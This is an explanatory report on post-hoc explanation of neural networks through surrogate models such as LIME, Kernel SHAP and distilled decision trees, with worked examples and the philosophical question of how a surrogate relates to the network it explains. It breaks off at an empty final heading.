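# Post-hoc explanation through surrogate models, and the formal link needed between surrogate and network

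## What does a post-hoc explanation claim, and about what?

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of why the network produces its outputs, made after training and without changing the network. People want these explanations because a trained network can classify images or score loan applications accurately even though nobody, including its developers, can say why it produced a particular result. A common approach is to build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the outputs of the first (the target network), and to derive the explanation from the surrogate. For example, a doctor who asks why a network labelled a photograph of a mole "melanoma" may receive a short series of yes-or-no tests from a surrogate decision tree. These tests describe how the tree reaches its answer, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would settle whether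 they also describe, in any sense, how the network does.

### The network and its opacity

For this task, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, adapted an existing image classifier, a 50-layer ResNet. They replaced its last layer and adjusted the rest on photographs from a public collection of 25,331 labelled skin lesions. The resulting classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each possible diagnosis, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and the ordinary mole, or naevus. Its balanced accuracy was 0.838. This is the share of cases it labels correctly for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

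The classifier can be described as a function that takes an image and returns scores. It computes this function by passing the image through layers of simple units. Each unit typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers computed at each layer for a given image are the network's internal states. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes F for the function from inputs to outputs and M for the model that computes it. The distinction matters because two models with quite different internals can compute the same F.

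M can be hard to understand even if nothing in it is secret. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can know every weight exactly, compute the output for any input, and alter any part of the network to see what follows, yet they still do not understand the system. Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any group of humans to follow. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications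 of machine learning models in science*, apply the definition to machine learning, where networks typically have millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

Humphreys lets the meaning of "relevant" vary with the kind of process, and notes that one reader of a proof may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. A doctor or a developer would like to know which quantities a network computes on the way from image to diagnosis, and how it combines them, so the individual weights may be the wrong things to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these quantities features, and think that researchers have to posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. There may be no ordinary words for them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys came to speak of "representational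 opacity" in deep networks, and that he and Alvarado asked whether some of the networks' representations might be permanently unknowable.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of training from the opacity of predictions and argues that even full access to the learning mechanism does not remove the opacity of training. Post-hoc explainers, the procedures that produce post-hoc explanations, mostly don't address this problem. They start from a trained network and try to account for its outputs.

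### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and the thing that explains it the *explanans*. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is the explanans. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) adds a third part, the process that connects the two, such as a deduction or a causal chain.

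By that standard, Erasmus and colleagues argue, networks already have explanations. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification follows deductively from all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, the layout of the network, and the rule that the most probable class wins. The length of that list doesn't make it any less an explanation, but it doesn't provide understanding. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. Anyone who thinks an explanation must suit its audience will find this standard too generous. Still, it helps locate the difficulty with surrogates, which replace a correct explanans that nobody can use with a usable one whose correctness is in doubt.

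A post-hoc explanation can be local, covering a single output such as the label on one photograph, or global, covering how the whole model works. Guidotti et al. (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, give a decision tree as an example of a global explanation and one path through a tree as an example of a local one. An explanation that succeeds at one scale may fail at the other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explainer LIME, observes that features that matter across all inputs may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa.

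Some models need no separate explainer. If a hospital used a small decision tree to make diagnoses, the model would be interpretable by design, because a person could read the same tree that produced the diagnosis. Post-hoc methods keep the opaque predictor and add an explainer. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) makes this distinction, and also separates model-specific explainers, which work only on certain kinds of model, from model-agnostic ones, which work on any. Model-specific explainers use a network's internals, while model-agnostic explainers, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, use only inputs and outputs.

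### A tree beside the classifier

The simplest surrogate takes a few lines of code. In *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, the user trains a network on labelled data, collects the network's predicted labels for the same data, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those predictions. Such a tree applies at most three tests to any input and has at most eight end points, so a person can understand the whole tree. The procedure that grows the tree receives only inputs and predicted labels, not the network's weights or internal states.

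Tests on single pixels would tell a dermatologist very little, so Metta and colleagues used an explainer called ABELE, which has more machinery. It relies on an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses each image into a short code (256 numbers in this case) and can turn codes back into images. To explain one classification, ABELE

- encodes the photograph and generates a neighbourhood of similar codes;
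- decodes these into synthetic lesions and runs the classifier on them;
- fits a decision tree to the codes, with the classifier's answers as labels.

The classifier classified one lesion as a naevus. That lesion's neighbourhood contained 100 synthetic cases, of which the classifier classified 41 as naevi and 18 as basal cell carcinomas. The tree's rule for "naevus" had six conditions. One was that the number at position 7 of the code exceed −1.01. If it did not, the tree's answer changed to basal cell carcinoma.

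The classifier contains no "position 7". It works on pixels and never receives the autoencoder's codes, and Metta and colleagues stress that ABELE runs with any classifier. The tree therefore has different inputs and variables from the classifier, and it applies only around one photograph. Users see synthetic lesions generated from the rule, not the rule itself, along with a map that colours parts of the photograph. Metta and colleagues make a claim about the network when they say the map lets users see which parts were important to it.

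In a survey of 156 people, average confidence in a classifier's diagnoses rose from 67.69% to 77.12% after participants saw the explanations. The largest rise, 21.95%, came on the one case the classifier had got wrong. An explanation can therefore raise confidence in a wrong diagnosis, so users' finding an explanation convincing is poor evidence that it is correct.

### Three questions in one "why"

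Someone who asks "Why melanoma?" could be asking at least three things. They may want to know what the network outputs for different images, for example that it labels this image "melanoma" but would label a slightly paler version "naevus". They may want to know how the network computes that output, and then the answer has to mention internal states and what they do. Or they may be asking about the world, namely what makes a melanoma different from a mole, which is a question for pathologists.

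An explanation can give a sound medical reason for a diagnosis without describing how the network reached it. Suppose that many of the melanoma photographs used in training included a ruler, and that the network relies on the ruler. Its outputs might be right on every test image that shares this quirk, but an explanation that cited the lesion's irregular border would be false about the network. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* says that clinicians need to find out whether a model uses the structure of the lesion or some artefact of the image, and it warns against taking an explainer's output as proof that a model is reliable.

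When Metta and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's codes in three dimensions, melanomas and naevi fell largely into separate regions, which they took to suggest a difference in biomarkers between the two. Such a difference may exist, but the plot describes only how the autoencoder arranges images. Neither the plot nor the suggestion about disease explains the classifier's diagnoses, which were the thing to be explained.

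Buijsman and Durán, drawing on Srećković and colleagues, capture part of this difference by separating explanations of the process behind a prediction from explanations of the phenomenon predicted. (Whether an opaque network can help explain the phenomenon is a separate dispute.) Räz's notation, which sorts explanations by what they draw on and what they explain, is more useful for classifying surrogates. Someone with only black-box access to a model feeds it new data, D′, and studies the outputs. The explanans then consists of D′ and F, the explanandum is F, and M is in neither. A tree fitted to a classifier's labels uses exactly these materials, so it is well suited to support claims about what the network outputs, but claims about how the network computes those outputs need more than D′ and F.

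### Fidelity and faithfulness

This report distinguishes *fidelity* from *faithfulness*, though many writers use the words interchangeably. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the target network's on a stated set of inputs. If the tree and the classifier gave the same label to 95 of the 100 synthetic lesions, the tree's fidelity on that set would be 95%. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation correctly describes what the network computes or relies on. A tree that tested only the lesions' borders could agree with the ruler-reliant network on all 100 lesions if the borders perfectly predicted whether a ruler was present in those images. The tree would then have perfect fidelity on that set but be unfaithful, because the network relies on rulers.

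Usage in the literature is looser. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an introduction to the field, defines faithfulness as agreement between the two models' predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, deliberately takes a behavioural view, in which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This view has much in its favour, since it yields a test that anyone can run and users often want prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps in the explanation also closely match the network's activations layer by layer. The lesion tree is hardly a candidate for explanatory faithfulness as it stands, because its conditions concern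 the autoencoder's code and it doesn't specify which activations they should match.

People who agree that faithfulness is about behaviour still have to decide which behaviour counts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out the important words in a text. *Sufficiency* keeps only the chosen words and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. *Comprehensiveness* deletes them and checks whether it no longer does. If a text contains two words, either of which is enough for the prediction, an explanation that names just one scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves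 choices open, and that these have to be justified by the setting. The choice matters because lenders in the United States must by law state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and some now propose to generate those reasons with explainers.

Metta and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They removed pixels in the order of importance the coloured map gave them and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Over 200 images, ABELE's maps scored 0.461 on average and LIME's 0.736, where lower is better. This is evidence about the classifier, because the test runs the classifier on the altered images. It supports the map, but it is not evidence about whether anything in the classifier corresponds to a threshold at position 7.

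*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states the usual working assumption that a surrogate similar enough to the black box can be interpreted in its place. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object to this step. They imagine an algorithm A that classifies skin cancers and an interpretable predictor P that relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to a diagnosis. Someone who consults P has an appealing picture, a heat map or a tree, but their belief that it represents the inner workings of A is "still unjustified". Durán and Jongsma add that P is as opaque as A. That seems too strong for a tree with three tests on familiar quantities, which anyone can follow by hand, though it fits the lesion tree well enough, since another neural network supplies its variables. The objection doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because someone could understand every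 branch of P and still have learned only about P. They would also need a reason to think that a fact about the tree is a fact about the classifier.

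## How do model-agnostic methods explain through a second model?

A model-agnostic explainer uses only the target network's inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes two approaches: fitting an interpretable model to the target's predictions, or changing the inputs and observing how the predictions change. LIME and Kernel SHAP do both, for one prediction at a time. Distillation fits a tree or a list of rules to the target as a whole. Each method requires someone to choose which inputs to send, how much weight to give each, and what form the surrogate may take. These choices can change the explanation even when the target stays the same.

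### LIME

For example, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) can estimate which words mattered when a classifier assigned a message to an atheism newsgroup, an early kind of online forum.

1. It represents the message as a list of ones, one for each word. The classifier itself may use quite different inputs.
2. It makes perturbed copies by deleting words at random, which turns some of the ones into zeros.
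3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using at most K words, and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

For images, patches of similar neighbouring pixels take the place of words, and greying out a patch counts as deleting it.

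Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and x for the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* defines the explanation of f(x) as the g, from some class of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the steps above it is zero for a model with K or fewer non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. L adds up the weighted disagreement between the two models over the perturbed copies:

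L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a copy written as ones and zeros, and z is the same copy in the form the classifier accepts. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls as D grows. An exact search for the best K words would take too long, so LIME picks K words with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

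The newsgroup classifier labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one message named "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" occurs in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The explanation led users to a defect that the accuracy score did not reveal, and they could confirm it from the training data without relying on LIME.

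LIME can also fail in two ways its inventors acknowledge. If a classifier labels sepia-toned images "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because every patch is sepia. If f is strongly non-linear even close to x, no linear g will fit it well there. Users can detect a poor fit by computing the loss on the copies.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, propose to view any explanation of a prediction as itself a model. They concentrate on surrogates of the form

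g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's linear model has this form. The coefficient φᵢ is the share of the output that the explanation assigns to feature i, and Lundberg and Lee set three requirements for the shares:

- *Local accuracy*: φ₀ and the shares of the features present in x add up to f(x).
- *Missingness*: an absent feature gets a share of zero.
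- *Consistency*: if the target changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share does not fall.

Only one set of shares, the Shapley values, meets all three conditions. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. To compute them for a prediction, one adds the features in some order, notes how the expected output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's changes over all orders. With M features there are 2^M subsets to consider, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical as M grows.

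Kernel SHAP obtains the same values by regression. It keeps LIME's squared loss, drops the complexity penalty, and gives a copy with k of the M features present the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, copies that keep one or three features get a weight of 0.25 and copies that keep two get 0.125. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, which forces the surrogate to match the target exactly at those two points. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features disappear. This makes a practical difference: *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the two kernels attribute non-linear effects to features quite differently.

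Even after the kernel is settled, someone must choose what value to give an "absent" feature, because most models cannot accept an input with gaps. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the expected output given the features that are present. In practice, Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent and fills the gaps from a background sample or a single baseline input. The uniqueness theorem applies only after the method for filling the gaps has been chosen.

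The computation these methods require has led to further approximations. FastSHAP, one of several described in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), trains a separate model to predict SHAP scores. The explanation then comes from a model that predicts the surrogate's coefficients, which is one step further from the target model.

### Distillation into a tree or a list of rules

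Distillation builds a single surrogate for the whole target model. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thing to be explained is then the function the model computes rather than a single output.

The simplest version fits a tree to the target's labels for existing data, as in the few lines of code described earlier. Its weakness is that every test in the tree divides the data, so the lower branches rest on very few cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, get round this by making new data where the tree needs them. Their algorithm

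- estimates how the inputs are distributed, by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data;
- starts with a tree that has a single end point, or leaf;
- samples new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a leaf, and asks the target to label them;
- uses these labels to find the test that best separates the classes, splits the leaf where the gain is largest, and continues until the tree reaches a set size.

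Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, a standard algorithm, on twelve problems, and theirs had higher fidelity on all twelve. They measured agreement with the network by F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. For a neural network trained on 366 dermatology cases, their tree scored 0.997 and CART's scored 0.964. For a network trained on 97 prostate cancer cases, the scores were 0.842 and 0.820.

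Bastani and colleagues also checked whether their algorithm gives the same tree each time. They extracted ten trees from one random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk, and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold with 2,000 samples, and 67% did with 20,000. They prove that the trees converge to a single tree as the number of samples increases, but the differences remaining at 20,000 cast some doubt on their claim that a tree that approximates the target well "mirrors the computation" the target performs. That claim is about the target's inner workings, while the evidence for it is agreement on outputs.

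Other surrogates of this kind include rule lists, which are chains of if-then-else statements. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) reviews another way to find a good tree, in which Evans and colleagues breed populations of trees and select for both agreement with the target and a small number of splits. Their trees predicted about as well as Bayesian rule lists, logistic regression and two other kinds of tree, and were much less complex. But not every method that produces a single tree is model-agnostic. Guidotti et al. note that some methods for summarising a random forest also use internal features of its trees.

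*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) explains a single prediction with a local rule called an "anchor", a condition that almost guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. In a model that predicts incomes, the anchor for one person was having no education beyond high school. When this condition held, the model nearly always predicted an income of $50,000 or less.

### One target, several explanations

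The builder's choices can matter a lot even when the target is very small. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes XOR perfectly, and someone wants to explain why it outputs 0 at (1,1). They can query all four possible inputs, so there is no sampling error.

Take LIME first. Give the instance (1,1) weight 1, the two points with one feature flipped weight w, and the point with both flipped weight w². LIME's own kernel produces these weights if the squared distance is the number of flipped features, with w = exp(−1/σ²). A value of w near 1 therefore means a wide neighbourhood, and a value near 0 a narrow one. Now fit g = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ by weighted least squares. The solution is

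b₁ = b₂ = −(1 − w)/(1 + w), with b₀ = 2/(1 + w)².

For w = 1, both coefficients are 0 and the surrogate outputs 0.5 everywhere, as if neither feature mattered. For w = 0.5, both are −1/3. As w tends to 0, they tend to −1 and the surrogate approaches 2 − x₁ − x₂. This limit matches the target at (1,1) and at both neighbouring points, but at (0,0) it is 2 and the target is 0.

For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is what value an absent feature takes. If it takes 0, the baseline is (0,0). Adding feature 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average contribution is 0. The same is true of feature 2. If the background is instead uniform, so that an absent feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 0.5 with no feature known, 0.5 with one known, and 0 with both. Each feature then changes nothing when added first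 and lowers the expected output by 0.5 when added second, so each gets −0.25.

| Surrogate | Builder's choice | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | w = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | w = 0.5 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| LIME | w tends to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | uniform background | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley values | baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | baseline (1,0) | 0 | −1 |

The network is the same in every row, and all three sets of Shapley values satisfy Lundberg and Lee's requirements. The values differ because each set explains the output relative to a different baseline: an average output of 0.5, the output 0 at (0,0), or the output 1 at (1,0). A reader who sees two zeros without knowing the baseline will probably conclude that the features are irrelevant, although flipping either one changes the output.

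A tree with four leaves can reproduce XOR exactly, testing either feature first, but an algorithm that adds one test at a time may not find it. If the four inputs are equally likely, splitting on either feature leaves as many ones as zeros on each side, so the first test brings no gain. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm stops when the gain is zero, so with exact probabilities it would return a single leaf. With sampled data, a chance imbalance would probably trigger a first split, after which the rest of the tree is easy to find. An anchor would have to include both features, since fixing only one leaves the output equally likely to be zero or one.

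XOR is an extreme case because no linear surrogate approximates it well. If the target were linear in the two binary features, LIME would return the same coefficients for every w above zero, but the Shapley values would still depend on the background. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its actual and average values, and the background determines the average.

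*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more harshly that, in general, a single local explanation gives no tangible information about the target's decision function unless one can assume that the target is simple or that the explanation stays stable around the input. The XOR figures fit this conclusion, since a user who receives only the two coefficients cannot recover the four outputs. However, the conclusion only concerns what can be *deduced* from an explanation. The LIME explanation of the newsgroup classifier supported no deduction either, but it suggested a defect worth checking.

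### Eight methods as function approximation

LIME and Kernel SHAP explicitly fit a second model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and Occlusion, along with five other methods, give the coefficients of a linear surrogate that best fits the target near the input x. Like many other popular methods, these three don't appear to fit a second model. Vanilla Gradients reports how steeply the output changes with each input feature at x, SmoothGrad averages these slopes over noisy copies of x, and Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in output.

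The local function approximation framework needs a class of surrogates, a neighbourhood (a rule for drawing perturbed inputs around the input x), and a loss that measures how much the surrogate and the network disagree. The explanation is the surrogate with the lowest expected loss over the neighbourhood. All eight methods use linear surrogates but differ in their neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | Neighbourhood of x | What the surrogate has to match |
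|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | x multiplied by a number that approaches 1 | gradients |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | outputs |
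| Kernel SHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | the change in output |

SmoothGrad returns the coefficients of the linear surrogate whose gradient has the smallest mean squared distance from the target's gradients at noisy copies of the input. This follows because a linear surrogate's gradient is its list of coefficients at every point, and the list that minimizes the distance is the average of the target's gradients, which SmoothGrad computes.

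The short proof also shows how little the result requires. Any average minimises a mean squared distance, so one can redescribe almost any averaging procedure as fitting a model, even though nobody who runs SmoothGrad fits one. The redescription is still useful because it leads us to ask over which inputs a linear model describes the target well, which a map of averaged slopes tends to obscure.

Han and colleagues then consider what each method returns for a linear target, for which a perfect surrogate exists. If the target multiplies one feature by 3, and that feature equals 2 at the input, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME return the coefficient, 3. The other five methods return 6, the coefficient multiplied by the input. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who takes 6 for the coefficient will be wrong about the target. Setting features to zero can also miss an effect entirely.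 If the target multiplies a feature by a constant and outputs the sine of the product, and the product equals π at x, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or removed. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion therefore assign the feature zero, although the output rises to 1 between those two values of the feature.

Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when no surrogate in the class can match the target everywhere. Let d be the worst-case loss, over all inputs, of the best surrogate in the class. However well a surrogate fits the neighbourhood it was trained on, its worst loss is at least d on some other neighbourhood of x, the input being explained. A neighbourhood that stretches from x to the input where the surrogate does worst is enough to prove this. For XOR with squared error, d is 0.25, because the best linear surrogate outputs 0.5 everywhere. The surrogate 2 − x₁ − x₂ has no error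 at (1,1) and its two neighbours, but has a squared error of 4 at (0,0) once the neighbourhood includes that point.

The theorem is modest, because the bad neighbourhood may extend very far from x, and few people would expect a straight line that fits a curve at one point to fit it everywhere. Still, it shows that asking for the best explanation makes no sense before naming a neighbourhood. An evaluator can even decide which method wins by choosing the test, as Han and colleagues' experiments show. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, altered the features that each method had rated least important, and measured how much the predictions changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when altering a feature meant setting it to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when it meant adding noise.

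Some methods fall outside the framework. According to Han and colleagues, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM can produce attributions that are independent of the model they are meant to explain. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass importance scores backwards through the network's layers by modified rules, and can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so they can't be approximations of that function. Lundberg and Lee, however, count both as additive methods with a surrogate, because the methods' scores add up to the output in the required way. Whether DeepLIFT explains through a second model depends on whether that requires deriving the scores by approximating the network, or only being able to write the scores as a model afterwards.

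### Methods that query the target directly

The claim that every explanation passes through a surrogate fits counterfactual search, permutation importance and partial dependence less well, because all three draw their results directly from the target model's outputs.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate a counterfactual explanation with a bank that refused someone a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have granted it had the income been £45,000. The explanation names some variables and their values, and states what score the target would have returned if those values alone had been different. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues stress that such an explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, whereas explanations in the earlier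 literature usually tried to convey the algorithm's internal logic.

Breiman's permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Friedman's partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows a separate curve for each row instead of the average.

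Applied to XOR, they disagree as much as the surrogates did:

- At (1,1) there are two equally small counterfactuals, one for each feature, and either changes the output to 1.
- On data where all four inputs are equally common and XOR gives the right answers, shuffling either feature raises the error rate from zero to one half, so both features look important.
- The partial dependence curve for either feature is flat at 0.5, so neither does. The ICE curves reveal why: the output rises with the feature when the other is 0 and falls when the other is 1, and the two effects cancel out.

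So the builder's choices still matter when there is no fitted surrogate. The builder has to decide whether to average and over what, or, for counterfactuals, which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues let that definition depend on the case, and they often prefer several diverse counterfactuals to the single closest one, partly because people can change some variables and not others.

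In a weaker sense, these methods also give the user a model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) treats every post-hoc explanation, including counterfactuals, as a representation of the target, or a "model of a model". The partial dependence curve fits this description best. By the same reasoning as for SmoothGrad, it is the one-feature function closest to the target in mean squared error, provided that the feature varies independently of the others. A counterfactual covers only two inputs, the actual one and the altered one. Permutation importance gives a score that cannot be used to predict the target's output for any input.

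The difference matters for Durán and Jongsma's objection that a fact about a surrogate need not be a fact about the target. A counterfactual found by running the target is a fact about the target, at least about its outputs, and involves no fitted surrogate whose fidelity could be in doubt. It does not show how the network computes those outputs. Wachter and colleagues accept this because they aim to help people understand, contest or change a decision, and they hold that none of these aims requires an account of the internal logic.

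Direct queries have a different weakness when features depend on each other. For example, shuffling height across a set of patients can produce toddlers who are 190 centimetres tall. The target still produces an output for them, even though its training data included no such patients. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation methods put a lot of weight on these outputs and can be highly misleading as a result. Its subtitle states that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model", so on this view a second model is still needed. Averaging only over realistic cases produces a curve that mixes the effects of correlated features and can show an effect for a feature with no predictive power, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains.

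Even a correct importance score describes only the model queried. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a variable may be important in one accurate model and unimportant in another. They propose reporting the range of a variable's importance across all the well-performing models in a class, and apply this to models that predict reoffending from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The range can also apply to a proprietary model that outsiders cannot query, but only if that model belongs to the class and performs well.

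### Use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still widely used. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends SHAP and LIME for individual patients, and partial dependence and ICE plots for a model's overall behaviour. One example shows how each feature raised or lowered a random forest's predicted risk for a single patient. The guide also warns that a high SHAP value may reflect an unmeasured factor rather than a direct cause. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) names partial dependence, permutation importance and accumulated local effects as the most popular techniques. Accumulated local effects is similar to partial dependence, but it adds up changes in the prediction over short intervals of a feature, which keeps the inputs more realistic.

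Scientists also use explainers to look for hypotheses. Oh and Jin cite examples from 2025 and 2026 of researchers applying SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals or gradient methods to a model, hoping to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. The examples come from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine and the earth sciences. Oh and Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model cannot by itself establish how the phenomenon works, though it can suggest hypotheses to test.

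Engineers use the same tools on models that stand in for slow simulations, such as those of air flow around a wing. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) describe global methods for finding the design variables that matter most and local methods for examining particular designs or failures. Engineers call the fast stand-in a "surrogate" even when it is an opaque neural network, so in their work the surrogate is often the model that needs explaining.

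Local explanations are less likely to be useful to regulators. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, it is hard to imagine that current local explainers could satisfy the European Union's AI Act. The paper leaves open whether richer versions, which would give more than one explanation at one point, could serve for audits and high-risk uses, or whether people should abandon local explainers for these purposes.

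## Why does the surrogate need a further link to the network, and is agreement on outputs enough?

LIME's coefficients for the XOR network changed with the width of the neighbourhood, even though the network stayed the same. Inferring from such a coefficient that the network relies on a feature requires a further reason. Durán and Jongsma argue that people who use surrogates generally don't have one.

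### A, P and S

In the example Durán and Jongsma use, A is the opaque skin-cancer classifier and P is the interpretable predictor, which consists of procedures p₁ to pₙ. Each procedure is supposed to describe relations among the variables and functions in A and to entail A's results. S is a person who believes that P makes A transparent.

S usually assumes that people can explain an algorithm's output only once they have made the algorithm transparent, a view one can call *transparency-conditional explanation*. On this view, a doctor can't explain A's diagnosis by citing A's track record or by describing what makes a mole malignant. Nobody can follow A's workings directly, so S uses P to make A transparent.

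1. P makes A transparent to S only if S has reasons to believe that P's procedures describe what goes on in A.
2. S has only P's output, which might look just as appealing if it described nothing in A.
3. S therefore needs grounds for trusting P, and according to Durán and Jongsma this means that P must be "sanctioned as transparent too".
4. P is also an algorithm, so S now has the same problem with P as with A.

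Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the opacity of A to P and then treats P as unproblematic. They stop there, but step 4 can be repeated. A second predictor P′, brought in to make P transparent, would also need sanctioning. If the argument works, surrogates can never meet the condition that transparency-conditional explanation sets. Durán and Jongsma instead look for grounds to trust A in an account they call computational reliabilism.

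### A five-line tree

Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans, and someone fits this surrogate to its decisions:

```
if income is below £30,000:
    refuse
else if debts exceed £10,000:
    refuse
else: approve
```

Durán and Jongsma illustrate opacity by imagining that a running algorithm is halted at any point, and asking whether a human can account for its state, say what state it was in before, and predict what it will do next. Nobody can do this for a large network, but if this tree is halted after the first test, anyone can say that the applicant earns at least £30,000 and that the tree will test debts next. By that standard P is not opaque, so step 4 fails and S does not need P′.

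Durán and Jongsma give examples of how P might be as opaque as A: it might create biased clusters or ignore variables that matter. But these are ways P could be wrong about A, not ways it could be hard to follow. If the network relies heavily on postcodes, the tree above leaves out something important but is still easy to understand. So the examples support the claim that S lacks reasons to believe P describes A, but they give little support to the claim that P is opaque.

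The regress is a real threat when the explainer contains another large network, as FastSHAP and the lesion tree (with its autoencoder) do.

Neither the loan tree nor the algorithm that grew it gives S a reason to think that the network compares incomes with £30,000. S could look for that evidence without using another surrogate, either by running the network on applicants chosen to test this or by examining its internal states.

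### The missing premise

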